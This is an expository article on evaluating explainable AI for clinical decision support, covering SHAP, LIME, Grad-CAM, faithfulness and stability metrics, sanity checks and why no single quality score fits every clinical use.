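# Evaluating explainable AI in clinical settings: context-specific metrics and repeated testing with clinicians

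## What an explanation of a clinical AI system is

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician predictions, alerts or recommendations about a patient. Many newer systems contain machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past patient records. The most accurate of these models are often too complex for anyone to follow by reading them. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that give people reasons for, or evidence about, an AI system's output. The explanation may be a coloured overlay on a scan, a short list of risk factors or a paragraph of text. How useful it is depends on what it describes, who reads it and what that person has to decide.

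### One alert and its parts

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about a system that warns of patient deterioration. Its algorithm predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score. The prototype screen listed the patients at risk, with their vital signs over the previous 24 hours. For a selected patient, it also showed a deterioration risk score and the three factors that contributed most to the prediction, in descending order.

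The risk score is the prediction about the patient, and the three factors are the explanation, a claim about how the model arrived at that score. Confidence in the score is separate from both. A risk of 45% already expresses uncertainty about the patient's future, but the estimate of 45% can itself be more or less certain. The plausible range might be 40% to 50% for one patient and 15% to 75% for another. Six of the 14 clinicians wanted the system to show how certain its predictions were or where it might be biased, and one doctor asked for confidence intervals in addition to a score.

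A correct prediction can have a poor explanation. Rahman and colleagues showed the clinicians they interviewed two lists of factors for the same patient, each from a different XAI method. The model had correctly predicted that the patient would deteriorate. The top factor on one list matched the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but nothing on the other list did. This did not much trouble the clinicians as long as the alert was right, though they were looking at a desktop prototype and every prediction in the exercise was correct.

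### The main forms

Feature attribution assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness* (Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical example, an early warning system built from Danish hospital records. For one patient with a 76.2% risk of sepsis, the screen displayed the ten most relevant of the model's 33 measurements, with fast breathing, a high pulse and low albumin (a blood protein) at the top. This is a local explanation because it covers one prediction. The researchers also averaged the relevance of each measurement over all patients who had the illness, which gives a global explanation of what the model generally responds to.

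Developers draw the attribution for an image as a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI, and 37 of these used attribution. The most common single method was Grad-CAM, which measures how strongly the score for a diagnosis responds to activity in one of the network's last layers. That layer still holds a coarse map of the image, so Grad-CAM can colour the regions with the most influence. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over the lower left lung learns where the model found its evidence, but not whether that evidence was a shadow in the tissue, the edge of a rib or a chest tube.

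Explanations by example present cases instead of numbers. The deterioration alert could show earlier patients with similar records and their outcomes, or a prototype, which is a typical case that the model has learned to compare new cases with. The clinician then has to judge whether the cases are similar in the ways that matter.

A counterfactual explanation states what would change the output. For example, there would have been no alert if this patient's breathing rate had been 18 a minute instead of 28. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) describes the usual procedure as a search for the smallest change to the patient's data that changes the model's answer. Several such changes may exist for one patient, and some, such as making the patient 20 years younger, are of no use at the bedside.

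Finally, a language model can write a rationale in ordinary sentences. This form is the most like a colleague's note but the least closely tied to the prediction, because the text is more model output and may not describe the computation behind the alert. None of the 33 methods that Ud Din and colleagues tabulated is a written rationale of this kind, although their search ran to November 2025. Findings about heatmaps and prototypes should not be applied to written rationales without new tests.

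### Post hoc explanations and readable models

Most of these are post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a model that has already been trained. The alternative is a model simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree or logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes a more recent example, an intensive care warning system. Its developers trained tree-based models on the vital signs of 1,702 patients, converted the models into decision rules and had experts refine the rules, so a clinician can read the rule that raised the alarm.

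With a post hoc method, both the model and the explanation of it can be wrong. LIME, a widely used post hoc method, makes many altered copies of a patient's record, obtains the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula that gives most weight to the copies nearest the real patient. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Di Martino and Delmastro note that if the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even near the real patient, the formula may not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately reflect what the model computed. Readable models avoid this problem but may predict less well. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The loss of accuracy has to be measured for each task; the rule-based system above performed well on data from a second source.

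### An attribution worked by hand

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, was the most common method in the 62 studies of clinical decision support that Abbas and colleagues reviewed. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the gain is the change in the prediction.

Suppose a model has two inputs, fast breathing and high lactate (a substance that accumulates in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). It gives a risk of 10% with neither finding, 20% with fast breathing alone, 25% with high lactate alone and 45% with both. For a patient with both, how much of the 35-point rise is attributed to each finding depends on which one is added first, so the Shapley method averages each finding's contribution over every possible order.

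| Order of entry | Fast breathing adds | High lactate adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing, then lactate | 20 − 10 = 10 | 45 − 20 = 25 | 35 |
| Lactate, then breathing | 45 − 25 = 20 | 25 − 10 = 15 | 35 |
| Average | 15 | 20 | 35 |

Fast breathing receives 15 points and high lactate 20. Added to the starting value of 10, they give back the prediction of 45%. For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

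φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the inputs in S. With two inputs, each weight is one half. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive division meets three conditions at once: the shares add up to the output, an absent input receives nothing, and an input never loses share when a change to the model makes it contribute more. The cost is computation. A model with 33 inputs has more than eight billion combinations of them, so in practice software usually estimates the shares or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

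The two numbers, 15 and 20, do not show whether the findings interact. Separately, the findings add 10 and 15 points, which sum to 25. The remaining 10 points arise only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits them equally. A different model, with a risk of 25% for fast breathing alone and 30% for high lactate alone, would produce the same two numbers without any interaction between its inputs, so a clinician who sees only two bars on a screen cannot tell the models apart.

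"Neither finding" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that lactate was normal or that nobody measured it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that every attribution depends on choices of this sort. One approach fills the gap with lactate values from other patients, regardless of how they breathe, while another uses the values expected in patients who breathe as this one does. The two approaches are guaranteed to agree only if the inputs are independent, which vital signs and blood tests seldom are. The paper concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report the reference they used.

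Above all, the 20 points describe how the model works, not what caused the illness. A drug that lowered lactate would not necessarily cut the patient's risk by 20 points, because high lactate may be a sign of the illness rather than its cause. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Lundberg himself, give this warning about SHAP in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. The same caution applies to counterfactuals, because a change that would silence the alert would not necessarily treat the patient.

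*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), uses the well-known example of a model that predicted pneumonia deaths. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Doctors regarded these patients as high-risk and treated them aggressively, which would explain the pattern. An accurate attribution for such a model would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and anyone who took this as a medical fact might withhold the care that kept those patients alive.

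### Who needs an explanation, and for what

That absurd figure for asthma is valuable to a developer. Finding faults in a model is one of the main purposes of explanation, and it is the job of developers and of those who audit a system before or after a hospital adopts it. They can spend hours on it, and they want to see what the model does, however odd it looks. An explanation with high plausibility, meaning one that agrees with what clinicians consider good reasons, may be less useful to them than one that exposes an error.

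The clinician at the bedside, by contrast, has to check one output in a short time. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* uses SHAP to explain predictions about where patients will need care after hospital, and describes explanations as helping to identify data to review before the final decision. Similarly, 12 of the 14 intensive care staff in Australia described explanations as a prompt to review the patient, or as something to weigh against the wider clinical picture.

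Explanations also serve learning, mostly for junior staff. Rahman and colleagues report that less experienced clinicians may use detailed explanations to develop their own reasoning, whereas senior clinicians look at them mainly when the output is unexpected. This is plausible but has little evidence behind it, because only two of the 14 interviewees raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, and the study did not test whether clinicians learned from them.

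Clinicians also have to justify decisions to other people. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* gives the example of a fertility specialist who could use an attribution to explain to an older patient with high-quality embryos how each fact affects her predicted chance of a live birth. The patient then uses the explanation too, usually without the training to interpret it. The effect among colleagues can be less benign. One junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that such tools become bargaining chips within the clinical team, because people trust data in black and white over someone's intuition.

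Some outputs need no explanation. The interviewees often saw little use for one in simple matters such as bed allocation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues more generally that explanation matters when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Its medical example is a system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will take the treatment. A person who sees the grounds for a recommendation might notice that omission, which no accuracy figure would reveal.

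### Three levels of evaluation and the meaning of efficacy

Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed the classification of tests that much of the later literature uses. In functionally grounded evaluation, one of its categories, a researcher computes a formal property of the explanation, such as how few factors it contains, and uses it as a proxy for quality without testing the explanation with people. This method needs few resources and suits early work, but it assumes that someone has already shown that the proxy matters to users.

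In human-grounded evaluation, people use explanations to do a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say which change to the input would alter the output. They can be lay people, which makes larger samples affordable. For the deterioration alert, volunteers could look at lists of factors and guess whether the model had raised an alarm. Correct guesses would show that they understood the model, but not whether the explanations help a nurse with six other patients make better decisions.

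Application-grounded evaluation tests that directly, with real users on the real task or a close part of it. It takes the most resources, because clinicians' time is scarce and the experiment needs careful design. It also needs a baseline, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest explanations written by humans as an important one. That is a demanding standard, but it does not separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction shown with it. *Interpretability and Explainability (2020)*, a short survey of the field, recommends that doctors make diagnoses with the system and that researchers compare their performance with "a reasonable baseline". The obvious choice is doctors working without AI, and comparing against them measures the value of the whole system.

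The efficacy of an explanation is the change it causes in a stated outcome, compared with showing the same AI output without the explanation. The outcome might be diagnostic accuracy, time to a decision or the share of false alerts that clinicians reject, and the change can be negative. Trust (an attitude) and reliance (a behaviour) can also be outcomes, if the researcher states which one they are measuring.

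Ud Din and colleagues describe a study that shows why the baseline matters. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with the prediction plus a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7%, and 88.5%, respectively. Accuracy with the heatmap was 6 points higher than without AI, but only 0.8 points higher than with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the order was fixed, practice or a further look at the scans could have produced some of either gain. The review cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect of XAI on decision-making, although most of that rise appeared before the surgeons saw a heatmap.

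## How explanation quality is scored without users

Functionally grounded evaluation lets a developer score thousands of explanations overnight and drop the weakest methods before any clinician sees them. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that each introduced a scoring metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Few metrics have a threshold for a good score, so most can be used to rank explanations but not to decide whether one is good enough.

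### Properties and their names

Each metric is a proxy for a property people want explanations to have. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2023) lists 12 such properties: six about the explanation's content, three about its presentation and three about its user. Dembinsky and colleagues use seven, all of which a program can measure at least roughly.

| Property | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
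|---|---|---|
| The explanation reflects what the model computed (faithfulness) | Correctness, completeness | Fidelity |
| Similar cases get similar explanations (stability) | Continuity | Continuity |
| Repeated runs give the same explanation | Consistency | Consistency |
| The explanation is short and simple (complexity) | Compactness, covariate complexity | Parsimony |
| The explanation fits what people know and expect (plausibility) | Coherence, contrastivity | Plausibility |
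| Every case gets an explanation | No equivalent | Coverage |
| The method is fast and works with many models | No equivalent | Efficiency |

Four of Nauta's properties have no row in the table: composition (the explanation's format), confidence (whether it includes probabilities), context (how relevant it is to a particular user) and controllability (whether the user can interact with it). Dembinsky and colleagues left them out mainly because they concern presentation or a particular user, which a formula cannot measure.

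Of the 41 groups, 18 measure faithfulness directly and 12 measure plausibility. The review found only two groups that had been applied to written explanations in published work, so most of the formulas below are for feature attribution.

Criteria for explanation quality can share a name but measure different things, so anyone comparing two published scores has to check the formulas. In *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (2024), Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of models that use tabular data and identified 20 criteria. They also compared earlier lists of criteria and found that "completeness" meant the number of cases an explanation covers in one list and the share of the model's behaviour it describes in another.

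### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a list of what drove the model's output to check an explanation against. Evaluators usually experiment on the model instead. If an explanation ranks lactate as the most important input, removing lactate should change the output more than removing a lower-ranked input.

In a deletion test, the developer ranks a patient's inputs by their attributions, replaces the top one with a neutral value, runs the model again and records the output. The developer then replaces the second input as well, and continues down the list. The score is the average output along the way:

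D = (1/K) Σₖ f(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the patient's record with the k highest-ranked inputs replaced, f is the model's output, and K is the number of steps. A low score is good because it means the output fell early.

Suppose the deterioration model gives a patient a risk of 0.80, and two explanations rank the same four inputs differently.

| Inputs replaced | Explanation A: lactate, breathing, pulse, temperature | Explanation B: temperature, pulse, lactate, breathing |
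|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| First | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| First two | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| First three | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| All four | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean of the four steps | 0.275 | 0.425 |

Explanation A is more faithful by this test. Both columns end at 0.10 because all four inputs have been removed by then, so the difference between the means depends only on how early the output falls.

The deletion score uses only the order of the inputs. An explanation that gives lactate 90% of the credit scores the same as one that gives it 30%, if the ranking is the same. The score can also mislead when two inputs carry the same information. If the record holds pulse readings from two monitors, replacing one may not change the prediction, even though the model relies on pulse.

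An insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores them one at a time, most important first. A high average output is good. Deletion mainly shows whether the top inputs are necessary for the output, and insertion shows whether they are sufficient. The two tests are closely related, since reading the column for explanation B from bottom to top gives an insertion test of the reverse ranking (breathing, lactate, pulse, temperature), with outputs of 0.30, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 and a mean of 0.60.

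Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also takes account of the size of each attribution:

Infidelity = average of [ I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

I is a change to the inputs, φ is the list of attributions, and I·φ is the fall in output that the attributions predict for that change. The formula compares the predicted fall with the actual fall over many changes, and a lower score is better.

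The earlier SHAP calculation gave 15 points to fast breathing and 20 to high lactate. Without fast breathing, the attributions predict a fall of 15 points, but the model's risk falls by 20. Without high lactate, they predict a fall of 20, but the risk falls by 25. Without either, they correctly predict a fall of 35. The squared errors are 25, 25 and 0, so the infidelity, which is their mean, is 16.7. Shares of 16.7 and 21.7 would reduce it to 11.1, although they would not add up to 35. When inputs interact, an explanation can therefore meet all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions and still have higher infidelity than another.

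### What replaces a removed input

Most models cannot run with a missing input, so "removing" an input means replacing its value with another. Suppose the developer used healthy values in the deletion test above and now repeats it with average values from intensive care patients. Many of those patients also have high lactate and fast breathing, so replacing these two inputs barely changes the record. The outputs might now be 0.75, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.40 for explanation A (mean 0.575) and 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 for explanation B (mean 0.488).

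Explanation B now scores better, although the model, the patient and both explanations are unchanged. Lactate stands out when this patient is compared with a healthy person, but temperature is more unusual when the comparison is with the average patient in the unit. Sarpong and Commey's advice to report the reference behind an attribution applies equally to the test of that attribution.

Dembinsky and colleagues list many replacements in current use, including zeros, averages, random noise, blurring, and values from a similar case or one with the opposite diagnosis. Zero is an especially poor choice for many clinical measurements, because a pulse of zero means cardiac arrest rather than missing data. A black square on a scan may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the covered region mattered.

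Remove and Retrain, a method that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, addresses this last problem. It also removes the top-ranked inputs from the training data and trains a new model on the rest. If the new model performs much worse, those inputs were informative. However, the result is an average over many cases and applies to the retrained model, not the original, so it cannot establish that the explanation a doctor sees for one patient is accurate.

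Velmurugan and colleagues cite studies of tabular models where faithfulness results often changed when researchers changed the test's settings. A developer can check for this by repeating the test with two or three other defensible settings. If the ranking of the explanations changes, the developer can't tell from the test which explanation is more faithful.

### Scrambling the model

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on anything the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests to detect this.

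The weight test compared heatmaps from a trained network with heatmaps from the same network after its learned weights were replaced with random numbers. The weights were replaced in stages, from the layer nearest the output to the layer nearest the image. Each stage removes more of what the network learned, so a heatmap that reflects its reasoning should change.

The label test compared heatmaps from two networks, one trained on correctly labelled images and the other on the same images with shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and it could only guess on new images. In the paper's medical analogy, an explanation that stays the same after diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random explains nothing about the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

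Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals on the way, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, also failed. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a filter would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and a reader could easily mistake those outlines for evidence that the model had used the anatomy.

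For integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the image changes from blank to complete, the result depended on how the researchers measured change. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of the network, and a rank correlation that ignored plus and minus signs remained high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The map no longer showed which pixels counted for the prediction and which counted against it.

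*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that some of the methods that failed performed very well on other metrics. A later rerun, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified did respond to random weights. It also suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Some of the change in a heatmap could therefore be noise.

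Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, so they are best at ruling methods out. A method that produced random speckle would easily pass the weight test, because no two of its maps would match. A developer can run the weight test on a clinical model without new patient data.

### Overlap with a clinician's markings

For medical images, developers often compare the heatmap with a region that a clinician has outlined. They choose a cut-off, keep the pixels above it and calculate the intersection over union:

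IoU = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

H is the set of pixels kept from the heatmap, and R is the clinician's region. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The hit rate, a cruder measure, is the share of images in which the heatmap's strongest pixel falls inside the clinician's region.

Suppose a radiologist outlines 100 pixels, and a heatmap covers 400 pixels after a cut-off is applied, 80 of them inside the outline. The IoU is 80/420, or 0.19, although the image may still count as a hit. If a higher cut-off leaves only 100 pixels, 60 of them inside the outline, the IoU rises to 60/140, or 0.43, even though the underlying heatmap is the same.

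*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) used both measures to test seven heatmap methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and a separate group marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. This benchmark matters because radiologists do not draw identical outlines, so a score of 1 is not a realistic target. Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

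A low overlap may mean that the heatmap misrepresents the model, or that it accurately shows the model relied on the wrong part of the image. If a model recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful heatmap will highlight the tube and score close to zero. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore treat overlap with human markings as a measure of plausibility. They also warn that trivial explanations, such as always highlighting the centre of the image, can score well on such tests.

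Comparing explanations with a known answer is still the most common approach in their review, used in 119 publications. Of these, 69 used human markings and 50 used synthetic data, where the researchers decide what the right answer depends on. For example, a developer could add a small mark to some training X-rays and label each image only by whether it has the mark. If the model learns this rule, an explanation's overlap with the mark does measure faithfulness, but a method that finds an artificial mark may still miss a faint shadow in a real lung.

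### Stability and complexity

If a patient's pulse changes from 92 to 93, a clinician would expect much the same explanation as before. A common stability score adds a little random noise to the record and measures how far the attributions move:

S = average of ‖E(x) − E(x + ε)‖₁

E(x) is the list of attributions for patient x, ε is the noise, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute changes over all inputs. Lower scores are better. Other versions divide by the size of the change in the record or report the worst case instead of the average.

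A method that named the same three factors for every patient would be perfectly stable but useless. Conversely, a faithful explanation should change sharply when the patient is near a point where the model's behaviour does. The score is also valid only if the added noise is harmless, which may not be true of a small change in blood potassium.

Attackers can also manipulate explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues describe attacks that alter an image slightly so that the explanation changes but the prediction does not. Other attacks alter the model's weights so that its explanations hide a bias while its predictions stay almost the same. The second kind matters to a hospital that relies on explanations to audit a system it has bought.

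Complexity scores usually count the inputs whose attribution exceeds some fraction τ of the largest one:

C = number of inputs j for which |φⱼ| > τ × max |φ|

With attributions of 20, 15, 3 and 1, a threshold of 10% keeps three inputs and a threshold of 20% keeps two. Short explanations are quicker to read, but counting inputs does not distinguish between leaving out noise and leaving out a reason, and an explanation with only one factor gets the best possible score even if that factor is wrong.

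### Five explainers on the same health data

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) applied six metrics to four public datasets on caesarean births, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and early diabetes. The datasets ranged from 520 to 26,284 records. SHAP, LIME and a third post hoc method, Anchors, all explained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Anchors produces a rule, such as "age over 40 and female", and the model nearly always gives the same answer for patients who fit it.

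The other two explainers were models that provide their own explanations. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up separate curves for each input and for some pairs of inputs. TabNet is a neural network that selects a few inputs for each patient.

For SHAP and LIME, the researchers measured faithfulness as 1 minus the average gap between the model's probability and the probability that the explanation reconstructs. They also counted how often the two probabilities led to the same yes-or-no answer. The table gives the range of averages over the four datasets.

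| Measure | SHAP | LIME | EBM | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, probability (higher is better) | 1.000 | 0.791–0.890 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Faithfulness, same answer (higher is better) | 0.994–1.000 | 0.538–0.983 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Inputs above a 10% threshold (lower is simpler) | 3.86–13.86 | 1.82–9.95 | 7.68–28.40 | 4.31–11.53 |
| Change under noise (lower is more stable) | 0.0002–0.0132 | 0.0422–0.0672 | 0.0000–0.0175 | 0.0000–0.0201 |

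SHAP scored highest on faithfulness, but Qureshi and colleagues point out that this was inevitable. The version for tree models produces shares that add up to the prediction by design, and this metric checks only the total. In the earlier example, giving all 35 points to lactate and none to breathing would also reconstruct the prediction perfectly. LIME's result is more informative because its simple formula could have matched the model but often did not. In diabetic eye disease, the formula gave the same answer as the random forest for only 54% of patients.

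The method that gave the shortest explanations varied by dataset. At the 10% threshold, it was LIME for births, TabNet for eye disease and breast cancer, and SHAP for early diabetes. At a 1% threshold, LIME used exactly 10 inputs for every patient in all four datasets, which looks like a software limit rather than a reflection of the patients' data.

EBM was the most stable for births and early diabetes, and TabNet for the other two. However, TabNet's accuracy was only 43% for breast cancer and 40% for early diabetes, while the random forest reached 97% and 99%, so TabNet's explanations for those two datasets are not useful, even if they are short and stable. The noise was also unrealistic because the researchers added it to coded categories such as sex as well as to measurements. They did not adjust for the overall size of each method's attributions, so differences between methods may partly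 reflect their units.

Anchors is also scored on precision, the share of patients matching a rule for whom the model gives the same answer, and coverage, the share of all patients who match it. With a required precision of 90%, the average rule covered 36% of patients in the early diabetes data but only 2% in the eye disease data, where it had 11 conditions. The rules also changed a good deal under noise. In the paper's example, one patient's rule includes an age of 47.5 or less before the noise and an age over 58 after it. Noise that small could not move a patient between those groups, so the example or the code behind it may contain an error.

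### When explanation methods disagree

SHAP and LIME explained the same predictions in this study, so their rankings should be similar if both describe the model well. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

Here n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings. In the deletion example, the ranks of the four inputs differ by 2, 2, 1 and 3, so the correlation between explanations A and B is 1 − 108/60, or −0.8.

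Qureshi and colleagues averaged this correlation over the top two, three, four and five inputs. SHAP and LIME agreed fairly well on early diabetes (0.66), less on births (0.46), and hardly at all on breast cancer (0.16) and eye disease (0.08). They disagreed on breast cancer even though the random forest was right for 97% of the cases. Agreement also varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.49 in the eye disease data. Both methods had strongly negative correlations with TabNet on three datasets, but TabNet's explanations were for a different model, so the negative correlations do not show that any of the explanations was wrong.

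SHAP and LIME can give different explanations even when both are accurate, because they measure different things. Suppose the predicted risk rises steeply until lactate reaches 4 and then levels off. For a patient with a lactate of 8, SHAP attributes the whole rise to lactate. LIME measures the effect of small changes around the patient's actual value, where the curve is flat, and may assign lactate almost no importance. The developer's choice of method then determines whether the clinician sees lactate at the top of the list or not at all.

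In *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, Brankovic and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in models that predict patient deterioration. Using records from Australian hospitals, they compared the explanations of two popular methods with the recorded trigger of each later episode. The paper's subtitle summarizes the result as "Untrustworthy but could be useful". This is stronger evidence than the single pair of lists that Rahman and colleagues showed to intensive care staff, but it mainly tests plausibility. A model that predicts deterioration hours ahead may rely on early signs that differ from the recorded trigger, and a faithful explanation would list those early signs.

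Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are faithful to the model. Adebayo and colleagues found that integrated gradients behaved almost identically on some measures to a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Both methods multiply by the image itself, so its shapes dominate their maps, and the two could agree closely even for a network that had learned nothing.

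## Why one score does not fit every clinical use

A single quality score for explanations would be convenient. A hospital could use it to compare two products, and a regulator could set a minimum. The case against such a score rests on four premises:

1. Most clinical explanations have no independent correct answer to score them against.
2. The properties people want from an explanation conflict with one another.
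3. Users with different purposes rank those properties differently.
4. Nobody has shown that scores computed without users predict how an explanation affects decisions.

These premises might support the strong conclusion that a general metric is impossible, or the weaker one that nobody has validated a general metric so far. Developers should stop looking for such a metric if they accept the strong conclusion, but keep testing candidates if they accept only the weaker one.

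### Explanations with a known answer

The claim that lactate added 20 points to a risk score is about the model's computation, so no one can check it the way a pathologist can often check a diagnosis against a biopsy. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, which covers clinical decision support, defines correctness as the share of explanations that are correct, but calls for a comparison with ground truth only "where available".

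Researchers can test explanation methods on synthetic data, where they know the right answer, but a stronger version of this test uses real scans. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes a comparison on about 45,000 unaltered structural brain MRI scans. The researchers trained networks on prediction tasks whose signal had a known source, ranging from a localized anatomical feature to a patient's own lesions. A good heatmap should mark that source, but Grad-CAM consistently failed to. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the inputs, produced extensive patterns that the researchers judged to be artefacts.

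With tests like this, a developer can reject a method without asking a radiologist, but the correct answer is known only for the constructed task. With a model that predicts dementia, for example, nobody knows in advance which parts of the scan the model uses. Even in the constructed task, the sizes of different brain regions are correlated, so a network could take some of its information from a neighbouring region. A heatmap that correctly marked that region would then be counted as wrong.

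The results may not carry over to other kinds of image either. In the benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, Grad-CAM generally located findings on chest X-rays better than six other methods. That benchmark used radiologists' outlines rather than a known signal, which may account for some of the difference. The first premise therefore holds for most explanations clinicians see, but not for every explanation a developer can test.

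### A collapsed lung and the drain that treats it

Suppose a developer trains a model on X-rays from a hospital's archive to detect collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and then take another X-ray. Many of the archive's images of collapsed lungs therefore show a drain, while few of the other images do. The drain is easier to see than the faint edge of the lung, so the model learns to rely on the drain. It performs well on test images from the same archive, but it will miss many collapsed lungs in new patients, who have not yet had a drain inserted.

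For a patient who already has a drain, one heatmap might mark the drain and another the edge of the lung. If erasing the drain from the image sharply lowers the model's output and erasing the lung's edge has little effect, the first heatmap is the faithful one. A radiologist would probably prefer the second, which would also score higher on any measure of overlap with a radiologist's outline. The ranking by faithfulness is then the reverse of the ranking by plausibility, so a score that combines them depends on how much weight each receives.

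An auditor needs the heatmap that marks the drain, because the plausible one would hide the fault. The plausible heatmap would also give the doctor treating this patient unwarranted confidence in the model when the next patient arrives without a drain, even though it points to the right part of this patient's image. The example shows that two measures can conflict, but not that the auditor and the doctor need different heatmaps.

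A poor score can also result from a fault in the model rather than in the explanation. *Clinical Explainability Failure (CEF) & Explainability Failure Ratio (EFR)* (2022) observes that most validation studies of imaging AI pay little attention to whether heatmaps are accurate, especially when the model correctly finds disease, and proposes a new metric to fill this gap. A poor result on this metric, like a low overlap score, would not show whether the model or the heatmap was at fault. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) raises the same problem with stability scores and proposes a version meant to distinguish a faulty attribution method from an accurate explanation of a poorly trained network.

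If the developer retrained the model on patients without drains, it might use the edge of the lung, and a single heatmap could then be both faithful and plausible. But people evaluate explanations partly because they do not yet know whether the model is sound.

Published rankings of heatmap methods also conflict. *A Quantitative Evaluation Protocol for Assessing the Clinical Usefulness of 3D Saliency* (Chakroborty and Liu, 2026) compared methods on MRI scans for Alzheimer's disease. Guided backpropagation was among the best at highlighting clinically important regions, even though its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, was unstable and matched clinical evidence poorly. But *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of XAI in medical imaging, reports that Grad-CAM++ had the highest overlap with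 radiologists' markings in studies of lung nodules, at 73% compared with 41% for standard Grad-CAM. The review also lists guided backpropagation among the methods most vulnerable to noise.

These studies show that a method's rank depends on the test and the setting. They used different networks and images, so their results do not directly contradict one another. In a thesis on the same disease, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chakroborty concludes that no single metric is sufficient and that common checks can mislead researchers about faithfulness.

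### Conflicts that remain when the model is sound

Some conflicts arise even when the model has no fault. Systolic and mean blood pressure usually rise and fall together. If a developer trains the same network twice from different random starting points, one version may rely mainly on systolic pressure and the other on mean pressure, with equal accuracy. Explanations faithful to each version will rank the two measurements differently. Explanations that agree across both versions must either give the wrong ranking for one of them or leave the pair unranked.

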